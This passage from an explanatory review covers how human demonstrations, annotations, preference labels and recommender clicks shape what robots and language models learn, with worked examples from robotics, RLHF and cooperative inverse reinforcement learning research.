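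The confident teachers of the light-up machine could not make this kind of check. Here, though, the research team noticed the misunderstanding and changed the lesson, so the improvement doesn't show that individual operators had learned to teach.

Some datasets have no common rules. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that robots trained first on its own data performed 30% better on average than robots trained first on the pooled data. Their advantage was still 18% when they used only a tenth as many hours of data. The two collections also differ in robots and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

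### What operators are paid for

News reports give some idea of pay for similar work. According to The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, companies in China offer around 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day, to people who wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes. The Los Angeles Times' *Showing robots the ropes, step by step* describes a man in Los Angeles who could earn $80 for two hours of footage of himself washing dishes and cleaning his kitchen, chores he said he needed to do anyway.

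These offers pay for time or footage, regardless of what a robot later learns from it. In the grid-world experiments, by contrast, people in the showing group earned more if their partner did well. A worker who films an ordinary evening of washing up is doing what the buyer asked for, and is close to being a literal teacher.

The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes an operator who makes robot arms pour the same pot of coffee into a mug hundreds of times, for up to eight hours a day. After each pour, he checks for spills and tips the coffee back into the pot.

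*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, a company that pays people to film themselves at work, increasingly ask for more kinds of workplaces, tasks and camera angles. Two people making coffee in different kitchens can provide useful variation without trying to, so a varied dataset is not evidence that its teachers chose varied examples.

### Recovering from mistakes

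A robot that copies smooth demonstrations learns what to do when everything goes well. If it reaches slightly too far and knocks a cup, it is in a situation that no demonstration covers. Its next move is more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from the situations in the demonstrations.

Suppose a task takes 100 moves, each with a 1% chance of a slip. If the robot can't recover from any slip, it finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it can recover from half its slips, it finishes 61% of the time, and if it can recover from nine out of ten, 90%. A more skilled operator can't teach the robot to recover by demonstrating the task more smoothly, because a perfect demonstration contains no slips to recover from.

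Dataset creators differ in how they handle mistakes. Khazatsky and colleagues released about 16,000 failed attempts along with the successful ones in DROID, but did not count the failures towards the dataset's size. Later users may leave the failures out altogether. For example, *MolmoAct2* (2026) trained a robot model on 74,604 DROID demonstrations, all successful and free of long pauses.

A successful demonstration can include a mistake, such as when the operator drops an object and picks it up again. *AgiBot World Colosseo* kept such recordings and labelled each with the time and cause of the error. They make up about 1% of the dataset, or roughly 10,000 demonstrations. The recoveries are informative, but they aren't a sign of deliberate teaching, because the operators made the mistakes by accident.

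Quality checks can remove material about recovery. *Visible Touch* (2026) reports that reviewing recordings for success after they were made shifted the dataset towards shorter demonstrations that showed less about recovery. The team dropped the success check and kept 397 of the 400 recordings, excluding only three in which the operator never moved the robot.

Researchers can also ask people to demonstrate how to recover when a robot gets stuck. Fortier and colleagues trained robots to work the box, noted the positions where they tended to get stuck, and had operators record several hundred demonstrations starting from those positions. These demonstrations were especially helpful for pulling wires and turning the knob.

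In another method, the robot tries the task and a person takes over when it goes wrong. The robot in *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) learned from 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 such corrections. The operators recorded the corrections after the robot had trained on the demonstrations. In September 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 recordings that combine demonstrations, corrections and robots' own attempts, 1,369 of which failed. The company argues that successful demonstrations alone can't fully capture how robots fail and recover.

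A correction depends on the mistake the learner has just made, so it is more like a tutor's hint than a finished demonstration. But the operator doesn't need to predict the mistake, because they see the robot make it.

### Skilled demonstrations and useful ones

Many flaws in demonstrations have little to do with how people think about the learner. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices typically move more slowly and less steadily than experts and make more errors. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) attributes uneven data to fatigue, inconsistent habits and momentary distraction, and describes countering these with rotating shifts, a quiet workplace and a list of twelve quality criteria.

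*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of simulated tasks with demonstrations from operators of different ability. Robots generally learned better from the more skilled operators. Skill here means how well a person controls a robot arm, and someone who controls it badly may still know which demonstrations would help the robot learn.

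Demonstrations from skilled operators can also conflict with each other. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, give the example of reaching for an object by moving down and then across, or across and then down. Both work, and people may not notice that they have chosen one. A simple copying program that learns from both may blend them into a movement that nobody demonstrated. Gandhi and colleagues measured how well each new demonstration fitted what the robot already did. Robots succeeded more often when the researchers removed the conflicting demonstrations or guided people towards compatible ones. Neither operator could have spotted the conflict by looking only at their own demonstrations, because it arises when the two sets are combined.

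Newer programs can represent several ways of doing a task without averaging them, but they can still pick up the wrong one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore ask which demonstrations lead a trained robot to succeed or fail. Their method trains a robot on all the demonstrations, has it attempt the task and scores each demonstration by

score = average over attempts of (result × effect of the demonstration on the robot's moves)

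The result is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The effect is an estimate of how much the demonstration increased the likelihood of the moves in that attempt. The researchers then keep the highest-scoring demonstrations.

In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot always slid the bin and always failed. For example, a sliding demonstration that made the failed moves more likely by 0.3 would score −0.3, while a lifting demonstration that made them less likely by 0.1 would score +0.1. The method can therefore find the better strategy even if the robot has never succeeded.

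In another test, the robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both movements, but the horizontal ones more often had a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally when the background was white, and brought down the book on top.

| Task | Success with the original demonstrations | Success after selection |
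|---|---|---|
| Tucking in the bin | 0% | 84–88% |
| Taking the book | 44% | 84% |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gains are large. The background colour misled the robot, just as brightness could mislead a learner about which objects are graspable. Every demonstration of taking the book succeeded, and the robot learned the wrong lesson only from the combination of demonstrations.

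Choosing the demonstrations that look best does not always help. Agia and colleagues compared their method with one that favours consistent, predictable demonstrations. On the robomimic tasks, that method kept more of the demonstrations labelled high quality, but robots trained on its selection did no better, and sometimes worse. In the bin task, it treated the more varied lifting demonstrations as poor, and the robot kept sliding rather than lifting.

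How much selection helps also depends on the task. For a simple lifting task in robomimic, about 15% of the 300 demonstrations were enough for the best performance. For a task of fitting one part onto another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

The method uses information about how this learner fails under the test conditions, which the teacher didn't have. The person who slid the bin could not have known that its weight would change, so a low score doesn't mean that they taught badly. Selection also can't supply a recovery that nobody recorded, although Agia and colleagues suggest that studying the most useful demonstrations could lead to better instructions for the people who collect them.

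### A robot that guides its teachers

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) tested whether people teach a robot better after it has chosen some of the demonstrations. With a joystick, 26 people steered a simulated robot arm to push a cube around an obstacle to a goal. They first gave ten demonstrations from starting positions that they thought would help the robot most. The robot then chose the starting positions for another ten, using positions gradually further from the goal for half the people and positions where it was most uncertain for the other half. Afterwards, everyone chose ten more starting positions for the same task and ten for a new task with a second obstacle.

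People whose robot worked from easy to hard needed less than half as much time during the guided stage, and their robots did better afterwards. The table gives the median for each group. Its last two rows give the results of a separate simulation in which both learning programs used one expert's demonstrations.

| | Easy to hard | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during guidance | 5 | 11 |
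| Gain in the robot's success rate after guidance | 15 points | 0 |
| Success on the same task after guidance | 90% | 0% |
| Success on the new task | 45% | 0% |
| Success with the expert's demonstrations, same task | 100% | about 40% |
| Success with the expert's demonstrations, new task | over 90% | about 40% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that people guided from easy to hard taught better and carried this skill over to the new task. But the last two rows suggest that the easy-to-hard group's robots could have done better on the new task even if both groups had taught equally well. Each group's demonstrations trained a different learning program, and the easy-to-hard program was much better even when the same expert taught both.

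The gains on the original task are stronger evidence because they are measured against each person's own earlier teaching. But they may partly reflect practice, since no group taught without guidance. If a program nearly always fails, its results are also unlikely to show a modest improvement in teaching. Nobody taught the new task before receiving guidance, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

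Participants' accounts of their choices are better evidence that some of them changed how they taught. Just over half of the easy-to-hard group reported later choosing situations of increasing difficulty themselves. In the other group, 38.5% said they had changed their approach, often without understanding why the robot had asked for help where it did. To find out whether the new habits help, researchers could train one program on everyone's demonstrations and add a group that only practises. Sun and colleagues' headset study included people who practised without the cues, so it gives stronger evidence that guidance can carry over to new tasks.

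### Shortcuts in written examples

People who write examples for language models can leave patterns in them that are unrelated to the task. Suppose a crowd worker reads "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and has to write one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. For the false one, "Nobody is playing a guitar" is correct and quick to write. If the worker often does this, a model can learn to label sentences containing "nobody" as false without comparing the two sentences.

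If "nobody" appears in 10% of the false sentences and 1% of each of the other two kinds, a sentence that contains it is false 10/12, or 83%, of the time. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured the combined strength of such clues. In a widely used dataset, a program that saw only the workers' sentences, not the ones they were responding to, labelled about 67% of them correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

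Each of these sentences is a good answer to the question the worker was given. Sentences like "Nobody is playing a guitar" cause problems only when a learner that doesn't already understand the task sees thousands of them. Workers may write this way because they are in a hurry or because they don't realise what a program could pick up. The patterns alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

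Some patterns in written examples are specific to the person who wrote them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined three datasets in which a small number of people had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input also identified each example's writer, and often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. A high score could therefore partly reflect training on examples by the same writers.

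Other patterns come from the people who design the task. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets and found that workers often reproduced patterns from the sample answers in their instructions. This may be reasonable, because a worker who assumes that the designers chose the samples carefully will treat their common form as part of the request, just as a pragmatic learner would. In that case, repetitive examples show how workers interpreted the instructions, not what they would have written without them.

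These three studies examined datasets built for older language models, mostly to test narrow kinds of understanding. The instructions and answers used to train current chatbots cover many more kinds of task, and other models write some of them. The older results are a reason to look for similar patterns in chatbot training data, but they can't show how strong those patterns are.

### Small edits that change the answer

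Changing an example just enough to change its label can expose a shortcut. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) calls groups of such examples contrast sets. Experts, usually the creators of the original dataset, edited its test examples by hand.

For instance, "The hall was empty" makes "Nobody was in the hall" true. If an expert changes the first sentence to "The hall was empty except for the caretaker", the second becomes false. The second sentence contains "nobody" in both cases, so a model that relies on that word must get one case wrong.

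Contrast sets are made up of borderline cases that someone has supplied on purpose, and they work like the near misses for the angry face. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models of the time did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

Contrast sets reveal shortcuts in a finished model, but similar pairs can go into the training data too. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to revise texts so that the label changed, without unnecessary edits. A worker might turn a good film review into a bad one while leaving the plot and genre alone. Models trained only on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, while models trained on both handled both well and relied less on irrelevant clues such as the film's genre. The crowd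 workers were not experts, so ordinary writers can produce informative borderline examples when the instructions ask for them.

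## Preference labels and clicks in training datasets

A crowd worker who rewrites a film review creates the example that a model learns from. People who label preferences usually have much less control. They see two answers from a language model, or two clips of a robot, and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores answers or behaviour. They then train the language model or robot to produce whatever scores highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

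### From a comparison to a score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A and B have equal scores, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, they should choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result.

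Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. Each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. In the example, that probability is 0.27 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for a label favouring B. A label therefore changes the reward model most when it contradicts the current scores. But labellers don't normally see the scores, so they can't tell which of their labels will make a difference.

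The size of the gap between two scores depends on how often labellers disagree. If 73% of them choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is 1, and if 95% do, it is about 3. If everyone chooses A, a larger gap always fits better, so something else in training has to limit it.

Labellers also usually can't choose which pairs they see, and this can matter more than how carefully they judge. Suppose a labeller thinks 250 words is the ideal length, but the model's answers run from 350 to 450 words. In every pair, the labeller truthfully picks the shorter answer. These labels fit the rule "about 250 words is best", but they also fit "the shorter, the better", and a model that learns the second rule may answer in single words. A pair with answers of 250 and 150 words would rule out the second rule, but the labeller can't request one.

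Labellers can still teach through the label itself, and some datasets give them other ways to teach. If they can rate how much better one answer is, they can distinguish a clumsy phrase from a dangerous mistake. In a comment, they can name the feature that matters ("too long, but don't go below 200 words"). If they write the prompt, they can pick a question that the model is likely to get wrong. The basic formula uses only which answer the labeller preferred, so ratings of strength and comments help only if the developers build them into the training.

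### What people compare

When the two options are clips of behaviour, developers also have to decide what the score represents. They usually use the sum of the rewards that the robot or program collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people compare these sums.

Suppose a delivery van is three steps from its destination, and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip, the van takes two steps towards the destination and ends one step from it. In the other, it takes two steps away and ends five steps from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

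Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best the van could have done:

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

From the start, the best possible total is −3. The first clip ends at −2 with one more step to go, which would bring the total to −3, so its regret is 0. The second also ends at −2 but has five more steps to go, which would bring the total to −7, so its regret is 4. If the score in the Bradley-Terry formula is minus the regret, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip about 98% of the time.

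Knox and colleagues use a similar pair to illustrate the idea, and suspect that their readers will prefer the clip with the better decisions. To measure what people prefer in general, they taught people a delivery game and had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while coins, roadblocks and road surfaces had smaller effects on the score.

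The final dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers measured how well each model predicted them with a loss, for which lower is better:

| Model of what people compare | Loss | Typical probability given to people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Quality of decisions | 0.57 | 56% |

Decision quality therefore predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Even when the difference in summed reward between two paths was the same, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more.

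People didn't apply the regret formula exactly, either. When the researchers let the weights vary, a path's end point mattered almost as much as the reward along the way, but its starting point had only about half the weight it has in the formula. People apparently gave paths some credit just for starting in a good position.

A program can still learn more from people's habit of judging decisions than it would if they compared sums. Suppose it wrongly infers that each step earns one point instead of costing one. Both clips in the first example then have a sum of +2 instead of −2, and people who compared sums would still split evenly, as they would for any two paths of equal length. But a program that earns a point for every step would score highest by driving forever and never arriving. Labels based on the quality of decisions rule out this error because they favour the path that gets closer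 to the destination.

Luck causes a similar problem. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss subtracts 10 points and refusing to gamble leaves the score unchanged. People who reliably prefer the better outcome will rank winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether a win adds 9 points or 11. But only the 11-point win makes the gamble worth taking. Someone who judges the decision rather than its outcome would prefer gambling to refusing when a win adds 11 points, even after seeing the gamble lose.

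Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels identify the best behaviour if they are based on regret, which measures how far decisions fall short of the best ones, but may not if they are based on sums of reward. When trained on about 18 to 90 labels from real people, a program that assumed the labels reflected regret learned nearly the best behaviour more often than one that assumed they reflected sums. With about 180 labels or more, both programs always did.

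The program that assumed sums reached this result only after the researchers added pairs that they expected to suit it, such as pairs in which one path finished early. With only the first batch of pairs, it did worse than a van that moved at random. The labellers could not have added the new pairs themselves.

For chatbots, the difference between the two models is smaller, because training usually treats a whole answer as a single step. It matters more for robots and for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a clip or transcript may stop before the result is known.

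### Bringing labellers closer to the formula

Instead of changing the formula to match what people do, developers can try to get people to act as the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted some people to compare sums and others to compare the quality of decisions.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group each path's summed reward and another group its regret, without telling either group to use these numbers. In the second, they taught people to work out one of the two quantities, had them practise with feedback and then asked them to label paths without being shown that quantity. They also trained people in the delivery game and then had them label paths in a new game about a spaceship.

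The last method changed only the question, which was usually "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to compare sums, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge decisions, which path reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows the share of labels that matched each target, first for people without special help and then for people with it.

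| Method | Target: summed reward | Target: quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four experiments, people who had no help gave preferences that matched the quality of decisions more often than they matched summed reward, as Knox and colleagues had found. So there was less room for improvement in the right-hand column.

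Displaying the quantities had a large effect, but developers can't do this in practice because they would need to know the true rewards to calculate the quantities, and then they wouldn't need the labels. Training people, a form of teaching guidance, is more practical, and it worked for both targets as long as people stayed in the same game.

In the new game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people found it too tiring to learn how to calculate regret and then learn a second game. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and rated themselves as worse at calculating the quantity they had been taught.

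Rewording the question is easy, but it reliably changed people's labels only when the target was summed reward. When the researchers added tunnels with random exits to the game, neither of the two new questions reliably changed labels in the intended direction. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each label as independent, although labels from the same person may be similar, so the smaller effects are less certain than the p-values suggest.

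People can also learn to give labels they don't agree with. After people had trained in the delivery game, the researchers asked them how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people who had learned to judge decisions and 4.2 for those who had learned to compare sums, although both groups followed their rule about equally often. A developer who treated the second group's labels as personal opinions would partly be recording the instructions the group was given.

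Better agreement with the formula usually led to better learning. The exception was the group trained to compare sums in the delivery game. Their labels fitted the formula much better than the untrained group's, but a program that learned from them often behaved poorly. The pairs they labelled were uninformative because the researchers had generated the paths at random, so the pairs seldom showed one path reaching the destination before the other. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that did show this, the program did better.

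The program that assumed people were comparing sums of reward learned more from people who had judged decisions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch. A program that treats judgments about decisions as sums of reward learns how far each move falls short of the best move. These scores are not the reward, but picking the moves with the highest scores still leads to good behaviour. A learner can therefore benefit from labels it misinterprets, if the misinterpretation is harmless.

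### A preference for familiar wording

Labels for language models may also follow patterns that developers didn't ask for. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people favour familiar wording. It used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating.

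To measure how familiar the wording was, the researchers calculated how probable it was under a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on human preferences. They then fitted the ratings to

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the wording) + noise

People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if its wording was more predictable, even when the other answer was equally correct. The parameter α measures this effect and would be zero if predictability made no difference. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

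This does not prove that the raters were biased. Correctness is only one part of usefulness, and familiar wording is often easier to read, so a rater who prefers the plainer of two correct answers may be teaching the system to write well. The case for bias is stronger for jokes and stories, where many different answers are equally good and predictability is hardly an advantage.

A small preference for familiar wording can have a large effect on the finished model. In the theory behind *Verbalized Sampling*, training raises each answer's original probability to the power

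γ = 1 + α/β

if the answers are equally useful. Here β expresses how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference for familiar wording) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

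A labeller who compares two jokes can't see this happening, because variety can only be judged across many answers. The familiar joke may be new to the labeller, in which case choosing it is sensible. The problem appears only when thousands of users ask for a joke and nearly all of them get the same one.

Training does not seem to remove the other jokes completely. When the researchers asked models for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer, their creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

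Human labels are only one possible cause of repetitive output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the text they are meant to imitate. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety while learning from written examples, before preference training, and others lose it during preference training. If the labels do contain a preference for familiar wording, collecting more of them would not remove it, because a larger dataset estimates the same preference more precisely.

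### Taste, error and correction

A label records what a person chose but not why. Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one, and 30 choose the short one. At least three explanations fit:

- Thirty people like short answers, and the rest like long ones.
- Everyone finds the long answer better, but people misread or click the wrong button 30% of the time.
- Everyone finds this long answer better, but 30 people think the model rambles in general and choose the short one to discourage it.

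The Bradley-Terry model scores the long answer about 0.85 higher in all three cases, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) is about 70%. But the developers should respond differently to each case. In the first, the language model should ask users what length they like or adapt to each of them. In the second, it should give everyone the long answer. In the third, it should keep this answer and write less elsewhere. The same uncertainty arises when people choose an answer that agrees with the user. They may share the opinion, may not have noticed a mistake, or may want the language model to argue less.

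Knox and colleagues could identify some errors because they had taught people the true rewards. Of 143 participants, they removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules, then another 35 who had at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. In total, they excluded nearly two thirds of the participants. Chatbot developers have no correct answers to check against on questions of taste, and if they discard people who give unusual answers, they may lose real differences of opinion.

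More information about each person would help developers tell slips, tastes and corrections apart. If they show someone the same pair a week later, a settled taste should lead to the same choice more reliably than a slip would. A comment from the person, or asking which answer they would want for themselves, can reveal that they meant their choice as a correction.

People may disagree about what a labelling question means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which labellers had to decide for themselves how to apply principles such as being helpful, harmless and honest, and their judgments often differed. They argue that developers should treat labels as answers to a survey, which depend partly on the survey's design.

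Corrections depend on people believing that a system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which people often changed their answers when they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgment to give the system norms they thought it should have. The people in the grid worlds who made detours to show which tiles were safe had been told to teach, but labellers may start teaching without being told to, because they know what their labels are for.

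### Listeners who train their recommender

Music and video services use people's clicks to choose what to show them next, so many people have long practice in shaping what a program learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how much people change their behaviour to do this. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them.

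Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The researchers told half the participants that a program would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what people in general like. The player chose the songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

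People who expected recommendations gave an average of 3.6 more likes and dislikes. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people went through songs quickly to give the program more feedback. If so, they gave up time with songs they enjoyed in order to teach it.

Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the program would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group nothing new. Compared with the third group, people who had heard about likes and dislikes gave 2.9 more of them. People who had heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer, although their instructions hadn't mentioned likes.

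People may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted, but that doesn't easily explain why those who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, such as pausing and moving through a song. Nobody had suggested that these controls mattered. Participants over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

People still had only a rough understanding of how the program learned. There was only weak evidence that those who were told it used listening time varied that time more from song to song, which would have shown the program what they liked. Expecting recommendations made people give more likes and dislikes, whatever the researchers had told them about the program. They may have been relying on habits from other music services.

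Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used in daily life or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so. That figure is approximate because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the results varied widely across ten runs. Some people avoided liking a song they enjoyed because they didn't want more by the same artist. Others used private browsing so that a passing interest would not affect their recommendations. One tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" so that YouTube would keep offering new things.

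Another listener hated a song in the experiment by the band Blink-182, but gave it a thumbs-up to help the program find more punk. The listener explained the false label by saying, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

### When a false like helps

Whether it helps depends on how the program learns. Suppose a listener likes eight out of ten punk songs, but the first one that comes up is one of the two they dislike. The recommender takes every click at face value and tracks only the share of punk songs the listener likes.

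| Songs rated | Estimate after honest ratings | Estimate if the listener likes every punk song | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

After one song, the false like gives the better estimate, since an honest dislike might stop the program from offering punk again. But after ten songs, honest ratings give the right answer, while false ones exaggerate how much the person likes punk. A recommender that also tracks individual songs and bands would wrongly infer from the false like that this person wants to hear the song again.

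This kind of steering therefore works best if the learner uses broad categories and knows little about the person, and if the person understands this. Someone who avoids clicking on a cat video because they expect one click to fill their feed with cats may be right. If they are wrong, they may get fewer cat videos than they want.

Many services recommend what similar users liked, so a false thumbs-up for a punk song can also send it to strangers who have no interest in punk. The company may draw the wrong conclusions about its own program from this data. Cen and colleagues describe a service that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The service would normally conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, but users may like them less and be clicking more to change them.

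Cen and colleagues measured how people changed their behaviour but not whether the changes led to better recommendations, a question they leave to future research. Their results show that a click can depend on what the person believes about the learner. Clicks that people chose to suit one program may therefore be misleading training data for the next.

### Labellers who exaggerate

A listener mostly wants the recommender to learn what they like. People who label answers for a shared chatbot may want different things from it, which gives each a reason to steer it toward their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing training methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

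One of these methods tries to make the least satisfied labeller as satisfied as possible. In an example from the paper, answers vary in two qualities, which could be conciseness and friendliness. The first labeller cares only about conciseness, and the second gives each quality half the weight. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for conciseness and 0 for friendliness.

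| | Value to the first labeller | Value to the second labeller | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both labellers are honest, the method picks A, because A's lower value is higher than B's. But the first labeller prefers B, and can get it by pretending to dislike friendliness, for example by reporting a weight of −1 for it. Their reported value for A then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while B stays at 0.75 because it isn't friendly at all, so the method picks B. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.125.

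This exaggeration works because the learner takes it at face value, but it also teaches the learner something false. The chatbot has learned that somebody dislikes friendliness, though neither labeller does, and this may affect its replies in unrelated conversations. The listener's false like, by contrast, could at least make the program's estimate of their taste for punk more accurate.

The example proves that labellers can benefit from exaggerating, but it isn't evidence of how often they do. Paid labellers who never use the finished model may have little reason to exaggerate, while people who rate answers in a chatbot they use every day have more to gain from it.

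Labellers can exaggerate their preferences even if they can only choose between two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a mild preference for A (a score difference of 0.5) would choose A about 62% of the time across many similar comparisons. If they choose A every time, the reward model learns a much stronger preference than they have. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that in the extreme case where everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, however slightly, labellers can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Training then in effect settles each issue by a vote, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

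Under those conditions, however, an honest labeller can't show that one issue matters much more to them than another. A scale for rating how much better one answer is than another would let them do this, but it would also give other labellers a new way to exaggerate.

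## Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

Any program that learns from people must either take their actions literally or interpret them pragmatically, as deliberate attempts to teach it. If someone clicks "like" on a song they hate in order to hear more punk, a literal music recommender may wrongly conclude that they enjoy the song. A pragmatic recommender could catch that hint, but it may also see hints in the clicks of people who are simply liking songs they enjoy.

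### A goal that only the person knows

The argument that a learner should expect to be taught starts from a weakness in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a literal teacher. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

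"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. Both act, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and a probability for each. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because they earn more reward when the robot knows the goal.

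In one example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip. A literal teacher makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the two items are worth only 1.00. But a robot that expects a literal teacher will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, because only then would such a teacher have no reason to prefer staples or paperclips. It therefore makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less than the literal teacher's, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

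Making one of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51 in total, while making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ). One of each is better than only staples when θ is above 41/92, and by the same reasoning it is better than only the other product when θ is below 51/92. To maximize the total, a person should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert performance is not always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects an expert performance.

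Another experiment simulated people steering a robot around a grid. The expert route went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A route designed to teach visited both of the grid's rewarding areas. In tests with 500 random sets of rewards, robots that had seen the teaching routes made better choices than robots that had seen the expert routes.

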